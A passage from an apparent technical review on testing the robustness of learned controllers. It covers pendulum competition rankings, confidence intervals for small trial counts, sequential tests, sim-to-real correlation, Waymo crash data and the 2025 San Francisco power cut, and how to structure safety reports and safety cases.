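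The rank correlation between the simulated and hardware rankings is exactly zero. Acados MPC's rise from third place to first is not very surprising, because the top three simulated scores each come from a single 60-second run and are too close to separate. VIMPPI's fall and MC-PILCO's rise are larger changes. On the pendubot, DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Pendubot Simulation Results* put AR-EAPO ahead of Acados MPC by 0.759 to 0.726, but Acados MPC won on hardware.

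The winner used planning rather than a learned controller. Burchard and Stark (2025), in *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem*, describe it as a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the pendulum and carries out only the start of each plan. VIMPPI is another method of this type.

Other confounds remained in 2025. The real pendulum had different physical parameters from the simulated one. Each team could book up to 15 hours on it remotely, with the last hour reserved for the final test. The teams also had about four hours of practice at the conference. The hardware ranking therefore partly measures how well each team used its time on the machine.

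### The 2026 competition

DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* sets out the rules for 2026, when the organisers dropped the simulation stage. Teams worked remotely on smaller pendulums from the start, without being told the machines' physical parameters. In the final, each controller had 16 runs of 300 seconds, four on each of four machines, with disturbances that the teams had not seen. A separate group ran the evaluation after the teams handed in their code.

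This design fixed several weaknesses of the 2024 trials. It prevented anyone from adjusting a controller between runs and reduced the advantage of a controller that suited one particular machine. But some disturbances occurred only after the arm had been upright for 3 seconds, so readers need the trigger coverage along with the scores, as in *LIBERO-MAX*.

The organisers had planned to give the finalists a pendulum with unfamiliar parameters, but dropped the idea after the teams struggled in the qualifying stage. They also decided to allow friction compensation, a small torque at the undriven joint, if no team could swing the arm up without it. The score would then fall in proportion to the torque used.

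Both finalists used model predictive control, so the final provides no evidence about learned controllers. LAR's *Our lab wins both tracks of the 4th AI Olympics with RealAIGym* (2026) reports that its team won both tracks. The team had also run its own tests, described in *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis, 2026), with ten 60-second trials per condition. On the pendubot, all ten trials succeeded both with and without random torque pulses of 0.1 seconds. On the acrobot, where the controller needed friction compensation, all ten succeeded without a pulse and seven succeeded with one. If the pulse had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about one time in five.

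### What ten trials can establish

A success rate from ten trials is a rough estimate of the rate the controller would achieve in the long run. A 95% interval contains the long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For ten successes in ten trials, the lower end is the rate p at which a perfect result would have only a 2.5% chance:

p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.69

The same method gives the other intervals for the 2024 acrobot.

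| Controller | Successes in 10 trials | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO | 10 | 69% to 100% |
| AR-EAPO | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| HistorySAC | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| EvolSAC | 0 | 0% to 31% |

Ten trials are enough to show that HistorySAC did worse than AR-EAPO. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as eight successes to one would occur less than 1% of the time. Ten trials are too few to tell whether MC-PILCO or AR-EAPO is better, because equally good controllers would differ by two or more successes about half the time.

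A controller that completes n trials without a failure may still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. For ten trials the approximation gives 30%, and the exact figure is 26%. (The table's interval extends to 31% because it leaves only 2.5% on each side.) Showing that a controller fails in less than 1% of trials takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails in less than 0.1% takes about 3,000.

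These calculations assume that the trials are independent and conditions stay the same. They apply only to one controller on one machine under one distribution of disturbances. Ten more trials on the same pendulum would narrow the interval but not show how the controller performs on a pendulum with a worn motor.

### Conducting the trials

Careless experimental procedure can create a false difference between controllers, and an uncertainty interval would not reveal the error. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed advice on avoiding this, with examples from robot arms that fold shirts, flip pancakes and push bowls.

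They recommend writing down the success criterion before the trials. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them counted this as a failure and one as a success. A criterion that covered the cup would have prevented the disagreement. Ideally, the person who designs the task writes the criterion and someone else judges the trials, because a second person is more likely to notice unclear wording. The pendulum competitions avoid the problem by measuring the height of the arm's tip.

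Initial conditions need the same care. In the shirt-folding trials, two policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the shirt's five starting positions and mostly failed from another. A tester who happened to give one policy more of the easy positions would have found a large difference that did not exist. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore start each policy from the same positions, placing the objects by overlaying a transparent image of the intended scene on the camera's view.

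Repeating the same starting positions also lets testers notice when something else has changed. One shirt-folding policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the positions. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight trials from the same four. If nothing relevant had changed, this would happen only about one time in 500. A tester who had run one policy before the reorganisation and another after it would have attributed the effect of the reorganisation to the second policy.

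Trials should alternate between policies within a session so that light, temperature and wear affect all the policies about equally. The person running the trials should not know which policy is active. They also should not be the person who recorded the training demonstrations, because that person knows how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

Success counts also leave out how a policy fails. In one comparison, two policies succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials at putting an energy bar on a tray. The first failed mainly because it did not grasp the bar or dropped it. The second always grasped the bar but sometimes put it in the wrong place. An engineer would fix these faults differently, and a person nearby might mind one more than the other. Evaluators can record such differences by answering yes-or-no questions about each stage of the task. For example, one pancake policy succeeded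 in only 4 of 23 trials but flipped the pancake in all 23.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Testers often look at the results after a few trials and decide whether to run more. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the risk of a false conclusion. If they test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of trials, they have about a 14% chance of finding a difference between two equally good controllers. A sequential test corrects for the repeated looks.

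*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that compares the success rates of two policies and can stop before all the planned trials are run. The tester sets the maximum number of trials, such as 50 per policy, and the acceptable risk of a false conclusion, such as 5%. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the trials, so in this example another 0.1% becomes available with each pair. Before the trials begin, it calculates which combinations of successes would be strong enough evidence to stop. If the results have not reached one of these combinations by the last trial, the test is inconclusive.

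In one hardware comparison, two versions of a towel-folding policy ran 50 trials each and succeeded in 56% and 92% of them. STEP and two other sequential tests would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials per version. In another comparison, which was close to a disturbance test, one policy cleaned up a spill in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug and in 28% with unfamiliar ones. The tests needed 7 to 14 trials per condition to detect this drop. In a third task, the tests had not reached a decision on differences of 8 and 9 percentage points after 100 trials per condition.

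Success or failure is also a coarse measure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores, such as how much of the task a robot completed. The share of time upright, used in the later pendulum competitions, is one such score.

Comparing many policies takes far more trials than comparing two, because each pair is another chance of error and seven policies form 21 pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance of even one wrong ranking to 10%. The method gives each pair a share of this risk, and when it ranks a pair, it passes that pair's share to the undecided pairs. It also chooses which policy to run next. On some data it needed half as many trials as a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

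After 5,106 real evaluations of seven robot-arm policies, five were still tied, with average scores between 0.40 and 0.46. The method behind the policies' public leaderboard ranked all seven without ties, and the order of the top five changed as more data came in.

### Whether simulation predicts hardware rankings

Some recent simulators match real-world results much more closely than the one in the pendulum competitions. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical scene with a neural network that generates video of what the robot's actions would do. Across eight robot-arm policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with those on a real-world leaderboard. The agreement improved with more simulated trials.

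Badithela and colleagues used another video simulator to evaluate six policies on the same leaderboard and found a correlation of only 0.05. The policies' real scores all lie between 0.35 and 0.46, so small errors can change their order. A high correlation is easier to achieve when a comparison includes some very good and very bad policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point and recommends adding rank-based measures.

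One such measure is the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) uses alongside correlation. It is the average, over all controllers, of the largest difference in hardware performance between each controller and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. For the 2025 acrobot, these differences are 0.139 for AR-EAPO, 0.391 for both VIMPPI and Acados MPC, and 0.202 for MC-PILCO. The average is 0.28, so a tester who relied on the simulated order could have chosen a controller that spent much less time upright. If the simulator had swapped only two nearly equal controllers, the measure would have been close to zero.

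Chance in the real trials can also make a simulator look worse than it is. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compares policies at several stages of training and finds that simulated and real success mostly rise and fall together. It attributes the remaining differences partly to imperfect simulated images and physics, and partly to having only 16 to 27 real episodes per stage. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) directly compares simulation with reality on only one task and three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both, which is too little evidence to establish a ranking.

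These studies mostly measure how well robot arms do ordinary tasks, not how they respond to pushes, delays or failing sensors. A simulator that ranks policies correctly in normal conditions can still be wrong about their robustness, because a disturbance may push the machine into states where the simulator's physics is less accurate.

Simulation can still reduce the number of hardware trials a tester needs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a few real trials, each paired with a simulated run of the same scene. The pairs show how far the simulator is off, and the method corrects the simulated average accordingly. In the ideal case, with unlimited simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is

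(variance from real trials alone) × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across the pairs. With r = 0.9, ten real trials are worth about 53. With r = 0.3, they are worth about 11. In practice even that small gain can disappear. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, notes that in the method's low-correlation test, the simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than the real trials alone.

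## Records from systems in service

A hardware trial may last only minutes, but driverless cars in commercial service have covered hundreds of millions of miles. Their records include disturbances that no tester thought of, in the combinations that actually occur. The records also reflect how the controller works with the rest of the service, including maintenance crews, software updates and the staff who help stuck cars.

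Service records rarely yield a disturbance curve, because nobody chooses the disturbances and the operator may record one only if something goes wrong. A car that brakes safely on a wet road may leave no entry showing that the road was wet. The operator then knows the failures but not the exposure, which is the number of times its cars met the disturbance.

### Crashes per mile and failures per disturbance

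Most published figures use miles as the exposure. If every crash follows a disturbance, then

crashes per mile = (disturbances met per mile) × (share of disturbances that end in a crash)

Two fleets can therefore have the same crash rate for different reasons.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 10 million |
| Crashes | 20 | 20 |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 2 |
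| Disturbances met | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Crashes per 1,000 disturbances | 1 | 10 |

Fleet B drives on quieter streets than Fleet A but is ten times as likely to crash when it meets a disturbance. If it moved to Fleet A's streets, it would crash about 200 times in 10 million miles. Passengers can still use the crash rate per mile to judge how risky each fleet is where it drives now, but the rate doesn't measure robustness.

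Without exposure data, researchers cannot calculate crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists the weather and road surface in reported crashes but gives no crash rates for these conditions, because the companies' mileage in each was unavailable.

A rate per mile can mislead if the incidents and the miles cover different driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles, calculated by dividing incidents from several jurisdictions by autonomous miles driven in California alone. Incidents outside California therefore raise the rate without adding any miles to the denominator.

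A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, explains on its safety data page that US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should compare its rate with the second figure. Using the first would make its fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

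### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo's driving software is partly learned, and the company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted in 2026. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. The data on human drivers are 2023 crash and mileage figures for surface streets in the counties that include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

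The researchers weighted the human data to match the places, days and hours in which Waymo drives. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average, and the share of driving done overnight is four times as high for Waymo as for people.

| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | −86% | −80% to −93% |
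| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers overall. If the human crash rate were not weighted to match that mix, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to between 69% and 75%.

An independent study supports the main result. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to the figure from Scanlon and colleagues. The study covers about 50 million miles and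 64 crashes. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Another method estimates exposure from the crashes themselves instead of from mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) assumes that other vehicles hit a car from behind roughly in proportion to how much it drives. In rear-end crashes, human drivers as a group strike other vehicles as often as they are struck, so their ratio of strikes to times struck is 1. For driverless cars from all reporting companies, the ratio was 0.121, or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle hit them.

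Abrupt braking could produce a low ratio by causing more drivers to rear-end these cars. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for Waymo, because Teoh and colleagues found that its cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars.

These comparisons have several limits:

- They do not adjust for weather, because human mileage in each kind of weather is generally unavailable.
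- They pool many versions of Waymo's software, so a recent change for the worse could take a long time to show.
- Driverless cars often carry nobody who could be injured. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in the share causing injury to empty cars. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so the airbag figures largely avoid this problem.
- They leave out freeways. In November 2026, as KTVU reported in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off them. Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones.

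Even if the comparisons had included freeways, construction zones would probably have made up too few miles to change the average much. Finding a weakness in how the cars handle construction zones requires counting how many they encountered and how many they mishandled.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic signals went dark. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025).

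Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for an answer.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
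| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and some cars stand waiting at intersections |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Fortune describes videos of cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of an intersection, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

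Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that company staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had to move two. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

Unusually, the operator also published a measure of exposure. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, cars would have made a long stop at no more than about 23% of those signals. The true share is lower, because congestion and ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. Waymo did not separately count the stops at dark signals, so the failure rate for this disturbance remains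 unknown.

The recovery time is also imprecise. Waymo says in its filing that service resumed "the next day" but gives no hour, so the suspension lasted between about 6 and 30 hours. The CPUC had asked how long the individual stops lasted, but Waymo gave only the two-minute minimum, which isn't enough to check them against a recovery deadline.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people they had added.

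### Disturbances that strike a whole fleet

The severity of the problem depended more on how many cars needed help at once than on what any one car faced. A test of one car at a dark signal would probably have missed the problem, because the remote agents would have been free to answer. Waymo said that asking for confirmation had worked during smaller outages.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the waiting time can grow. Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents, and each request takes two minutes to answer, so the agents can answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car sends one request every two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour and causes little waiting.

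In a power cut, each moving car asks twice an hour. A car that is already waiting makes no new requests, so the queue grows until the cars still moving make only 600 requests an hour. At that point 300 cars are moving and 500 are standing still. Each stopped car waits about

500 cars / 600 answers per hour = 50 minutes

A tester who tried one car at a time would measure two minutes every time. Doubling the number of agents would cut the wait to 10 minutes. Halving the number of requests per moving car would cut the wait to 20 minutes, and halving the requests again would return the system to its normal load. The example has 40 cars per agent, similar to the ratio KQED reports of 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars.

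Shared disturbances also reduce the amount of independent evidence in a service record. For the confirmation system, the San Francisco power cut was closer to one trial of the whole fleet than to 829 trials of individual cars. In the 3/n rule, n would therefore have to be the number of outages, and even a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles may have experienced only a few large ones.

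More fleet-wide disturbances followed in 2026. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that stalled Waymo cars added to gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. In November, several cars blocked traffic because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These events show that many cars can still get stuck at once, but not that the changes made after the power cut failed, since crowds and floods are different disturbances.

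A fleet simulation could test for this by disturbing many cars at once and modeling the agents, the phone network and the recovery crews. Its results would depend on the assumed number of requests, which the operator could check against its logs from real outages.

### What fallback systems hide

A learned controller in service usually has support. A fallback controller, often a simpler program, may stop the machine when the learned one cannot continue. A remote agent may give advice, or a person on board may take over. If this support works, the learned controller's mistakes do not lead to crashes, so the crash rate does not include them.

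Suppose one controller mishandles 1% of disturbances and its fallback misses 1% of those errors. Another mishandles 5%, but its fallback misses only 0.2% of the errors. Both systems fail in 1 disturbance out of 10,000, so their service records look the same. Without their fallbacks, the second system would fail five times as often as the first.

Early road tests show that collision counts can greatly understate how often a car would have collided without human takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving, mostly with a trained person at the wheel. The cars had 18 actual collisions or contacts. Simulations of what would have happened without human intervention added another 29, or 62% of the total. The simulated events are less certain because they depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

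For this reason, *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) warns that crash rates from supervised testing do not reflect the driving system's true safety. Teoh and colleagues partly correct for takeovers by attributing a crash to the automation even if a person took over at the last moment trying to avoid it, but their count still omits cases where the takeover prevented the crash.

An operator can also hide a weakness by keeping its machines away from the disturbance. Five days after the November flooding, Waymo paused all service in San Francisco before more storms arrived, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines*. The pause was probably safer for the public, but it meant the record would include no miles driven in those storms and no failures from them. A low crash rate afterwards would therefore not be evidence that the cars could handle floods.

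Fallbacks still count towards the safety of the whole system, because a pedestrian benefits equally whether the learned controller, a simpler program or a remote agent prevents a collision. Figures that excluded this help would describe a system that nobody operates. The crash rate is the right measure of the service as a whole, provided that the same support remains available.

The power cut weakened that support when the cars needed it most, because dark signals increased the demand for remote agents and made each car wait longer. Multiplying the two failure rates, as in the example above, assumes that the fallback works as well during a severe disturbance as at other times. A tester can check this assumption by measuring how often the learned controller needs help, then repeating the test with that help delayed or switched off.

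A fallback can also replace a crash with another kind of harm. Waymo's crash figures include a car stopped in the road only if a collision follows, so they omit a car that blocks an ambulance without being hit. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar, argues that the engineering standard for driving automation should set a minimum for an acceptable fallback state. A car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for advice might not meet that minimum.

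Until recently, such stops were also largely missing from official data. In a 2024 decision, the CPUC noted that its programmes did not require detailed information about stoppages without a collision. In the same decision, it introduced the two-minute measure that Waymo later used to count its 1,593 stops.

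## Organising the evidence in a safety report

A safety report records what the testers did, what happened and what they left untested, in enough detail for another engineer to check the conclusions without asking them. It applies the discipline that the CPUC's two-minute measure brought to Waymo's stops to a whole programme of tests.

### Describing the test

The report starts by identifying the exact version of the controller, since two controllers can share a name. In the 2024 pendulum competition, the MC-PILCO controller that came last in simulation and the one that never failed on hardware were trained differently. The version also includes more than the network's weights. Banuş and colleagues ran each network with input-scaling statistics and conventional control software, and a change to either could alter how the robot responds to a push.

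A safety report should give the training range beside the version, along with how often each disturbance occurred. The quadruped's training pushes reached 3 metres per second, but the limit was 1 metre per second for the first 8.1 million of 85 million steps, and 2 until step 24.3 million. Three quarters of the pushes came from the upper half of the range in use at the time. More than half of all training pushes were therefore between 1.5 and 3 metres per second, which the maximum alone would not show.

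The intended use determines which disturbances matter. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone that delivers packages through a forest. It may fly at up to 15 metres per second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and must put its load down within 0.5 metres of the target. From these facts, a reader can ask about wind, clusters of trees and landing.

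A safety report should give disturbances physical units as well as names. In that paper, the drone got past a tree in 55% of episodes in "medium wind" of 9 metres per second, and in 40% in "heavy wind" of 18 metres per second. The team's earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), give what appears to be the same 55% result for "heavy wind", with no speed. Someone who combined the slides' result with the paper's definition would think the drone had achieved 55% at 18 metres per second rather than 9.

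The rule for counting a run as a success matters just as much. In *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026), a robot with wheeled legs has to reach a series of goals in order. The researchers moved it 1.2 metres off its route, let it rejoin, and scored the same runs under two rules.

| Rule for reaching a goal | Not moved | Moved 1.2 m | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's centre comes within 0.20 m | 54.0% | 57.1% | 1.06 |
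| Robot's body touches a 0.25 m disk | 77.4% | 75.7% | 0.98 |

The disturbance seems to help slightly under one rule and to hurt under the other, but both changes are small enough to be chance. The gap of almost 19 points between the rules is not due to chance, because both rules were applied to the same runs.

Studies can define the same term differently. For one set of tests, *PredActor* (2026), a study of humanoid control, defines push survival as the average share of the 650-step run that the robot completes. If half the robots finish and half fall at the midpoint, survival is 75% by this definition and 50% by the quadruped study's. *PredActor* also ends a run when the body tilts by 0.3 radians (about 17°), while the quadruped could roll to 46°.

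Testers should fix these rules, and any pass mark, before they see results. *Hold Before You Step* (2026) did so for a humanoid that tries to absorb a push without stepping. To pass, the new controller had to recover in no more than 4 fewer of the 80 runs than the existing controller and take at most 80% as many steps. It recovered in 65 runs, compared with 62 for the existing controller, and took half as many steps. Both controllers are conventional, but the procedure would work equally well for a learned one.

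### Describing the results

The report should give the nominal result first, covering performance as well as completion. All the quadruped controllers completed every undisturbed episode, but their average speeds under the same 0.8 metres per second command varied by about 0.1 in either direction.

The disturbance curves come next, with the number of episodes at each point. Combined totals can hide that a controller does better on one type of disturbance but worse on another. In *Hold Before You Step*, the new controller recovered from 50 of 56 single pushes, compared with 45 for the existing one, but from only 15 of 24 series of pushes, compared with 17. These differences are too small to establish which controller is better, but a user who expects repeated pushes needs the separate counts.

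A report that gives a recovery rate should also state the deadline for recovery and which trials the denominator includes. Wang and colleagues divide by every trial they scheduled, and a run that stops early cannot count as a recovery, so missing data lower the rate. *PredActor* also keeps early failures in every denominator, but for a different measure it excludes motions that its software cannot evaluate. If 60 of 100 runs recover and 20 have no usable recording, the rate is 60% with the missing runs included and 75% without them, so the report should also give the number of missing runs.

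For each safety limit, the report gives its value, the number of runs that broke it, and by how much and for how long. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) recommends bounds on a contact force's size, its rate of change and its impulse (force accumulated over time). A robot can stay within the bound on size and still do damage by pressing for too long.

The worst-case entry contains the most harmful disturbance found, in a form that another tester can replay. It also lists the search's limits and number of runs. If nobody searched for worst cases, the entry should record that.

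Readers can check uncertainty most easily when the report gives counts. The drone's 55% success rate is 11 successes in 20 episodes, which gives a 95% interval of 32% to 77%. The report should also state whether an interval covers only variation between episodes or also variation between training runs.

Engineers can use failure descriptions to decide what to repair. In the 9-metre wind, the drone sometimes steered away from the tree too weakly and sometimes too strongly, and stronger steering would fix only the first fault. Linking each failure to its log or video lets readers check the description.

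The last two entries are the untested conditions and the claim that each result supports. They belong together because a claim must cover only the conditions that were tested.

### The quadruped study as a report

The push study by Banuş and colleagues supplies most of these entries, as well as a frank list of what it did not test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and training range | Three training runs, final networks; pushes in six directions, up to 3 m/s |
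| Intended use | Not stated; the tests cover a trot at about 0.8 m/s on flat ground |
| Disturbance | Instant change in body velocity, 0.5 to 5.0 m/s, at a random point in the gait |
| Outcome | No fall within 5.5 s, with numerical limits on contact, roll and pitch |
| Nominal result | Every episode completed |
| Disturbance curves | Published for all six directions; grid score 77.29% |
| Recovery by deadline | **Untested:** return to commanded motion |
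| Safety-limit violations | Not reported |
| Worst case and search budget | No search |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of 1.15 points in the grid score between training runs |
| Failure descriptions | Not reported |
| Other untested conditions | **Pushes that directly change rotation; hardware;** uneven ground; most other push durations |
| Claim supported | In this simulator, the controller survives these pushes more often than the conventional one |

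The three main gaps would take very different amounts of work to fill. If the researchers kept the velocity records, they could use them to calculate the share of robots that returned to the commanded speed, without running another episode. Testing rotation requires new simulations in which the push misses the centre of mass. A push of 15 newton-seconds (75 newtons for 0.2 seconds) that lands 10 centimetres off centre also delivers an angular impulse of 1.5 newton-metre-seconds, which starts the body turning. Most real shoves will miss the centre, so this gap matters for almost any use. Hardware trials require a robot, a way to catch it and many resets.

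The researchers state that they did not assess whether the robots returned to commanded motion. They may well have seen how the robots fell but had no space to describe it. A form that left both entries blank would not show which was untested and which was simply not reported.

### Existing forms

Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, propose a report card for large models that engineers adapt to a new robot. Its eleven items include the original robot, the data and adjustments the new robot required, safety interventions, evaluation runs and causes of failure. When the researchers filled in the card for nine groups of published methods, they could not find counts of safety events, human interventions and recoveries for seven of the groups. Readers of those papers cannot tell how much of the success depended on people stopping, steadying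 or resetting the robot.

The card concerns a change of robot, but its rule of separating trials used to adjust a system from trials used to measure it also applies to disturbances. Following this rule in the pendulum competition would have shown immediately which teams had tuned their controllers on the real machine. Sorting evidence into categories takes judgement. In the study, three researchers independently classified 21 groups of methods by the main work left to do on the new robot, and all three agreed on only 10.

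*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that scores each requirement separately. The engineer writes the requirements in signal temporal logic, and the tool calculates their specification robustness while the simulation runs. In one LIBERO task, a robot must put two mugs on two plates, with the centre of each mug less than 30 millimetres from the centre of its plate. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 45 of 50 runs. In all five failures, it missed by less than 4 millimetres and both mugs were resting on their plates. A slightly looser limit would have raised its success rate from 90% to 100%.

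The same task also produced successes that did not last. The benchmark ends a run as soon as the mugs are in position. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, keep running for one second after each of its 47 successes. The mugs stayed in position for the full second in only 16 of them. In one case the gripper was still holding the mug and lifted it off again.

On a task that involves pressing a stove button, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded in 99 of 100 runs between them, but 89 of those successes exceeded the safety limit of 140 newtons of contact force. The researchers then wrote a second requirement, which allows up to 280 newtons if the force falls below 140 within half a second, and 27 of the successes violated it. The robots' behaviour was the same under both requirements, so anyone reporting only the second count would need to say that the researchers relaxed the limit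 after seeing the first count.

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a regulator who can watch a controller but not inspect it. The regulator turns written rules into measurable requirements, scores recorded runs and tells the designer which rules need work. The researchers tested the method on a policy that drives in the video game *Mario Kart*. One rule requires a car that leaves the track to return within 60 time steps. The designers increased the penalties for leaving the track and for speeding, then retrained the policy.

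| "Stay on track", 100 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that satisfied the rule | 8% | 99% |
| Average score | −17.4 | 0.8 |
| Average score of failed runs | −19 | −19 |
| Worst score | −19 | −19 |

Retraining made failures much rarer, but the one that remained scored as badly as any before. None of *ROVER*'s example rules for turning scores into advice fits this result. The rule for rare, severe failures applies only when the worst score is far below the average failed score. With a single failure the two are always equal, so the rule can't detect it. The scores also don't show how severe each failure was, because every failed run received −19.

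A report should also print the numbers behind its headline figure. *ROVER* states that compliance with six rules rose by an average of 43.8 percentage points. That average includes a 53-point rise for a rule against sharp turns, but the table for that rule shows a rise of 27 points, from 9% to 36%. Using 27 points gives an average of 39.5. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the paper prints both percentages for every rule.

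*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reports. Evaluators at seven universities compared pairs of robot policies on tasks they chose themselves, without knowing which policy was which. The model summarises each policy's strengths and weaknesses from the evaluators' scores and comments. It has to cite particular episodes for every claim, and the software attaches the videos. The researchers tested the claims about performance in different kinds of task only for the strongest of the seven policies, and most of them agreed with its win rates.

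Linking claims to recordings would improve any safety report. A video can show that a failure happens but not how often, so claims about frequency still need counts. *RoboArena* lets evaluators choose the scenes, which adds variety but rarely isolates one disturbance. A model-written summary of such tests therefore cannot replace measuring a disturbance curve.

### From a report to a safety case

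A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The report supplies the evidence, and the safety case connects each result to a claim. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, by Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), sets out AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building a safety case alongside the controller. It adapts an earlier method designed for other kinds of machine learning. They demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out.

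1. **Scoping.** Engineers derive requirements from the vehicle's use and hazards. It must reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.
2. **Requirements for the controller.** They translate these into terms that the controller's developers can use. Here the controller does all the driving, so the requirements stay the same.
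3. **Planning the data.** The developers write a plan for training and another for their own tests. A separate verification team writes a third plan, which the developers cannot see.
4. **Learning.** The developers train the controller and run 1,000 trials. It reached the goal in 60.2% of them, and they passed it on.
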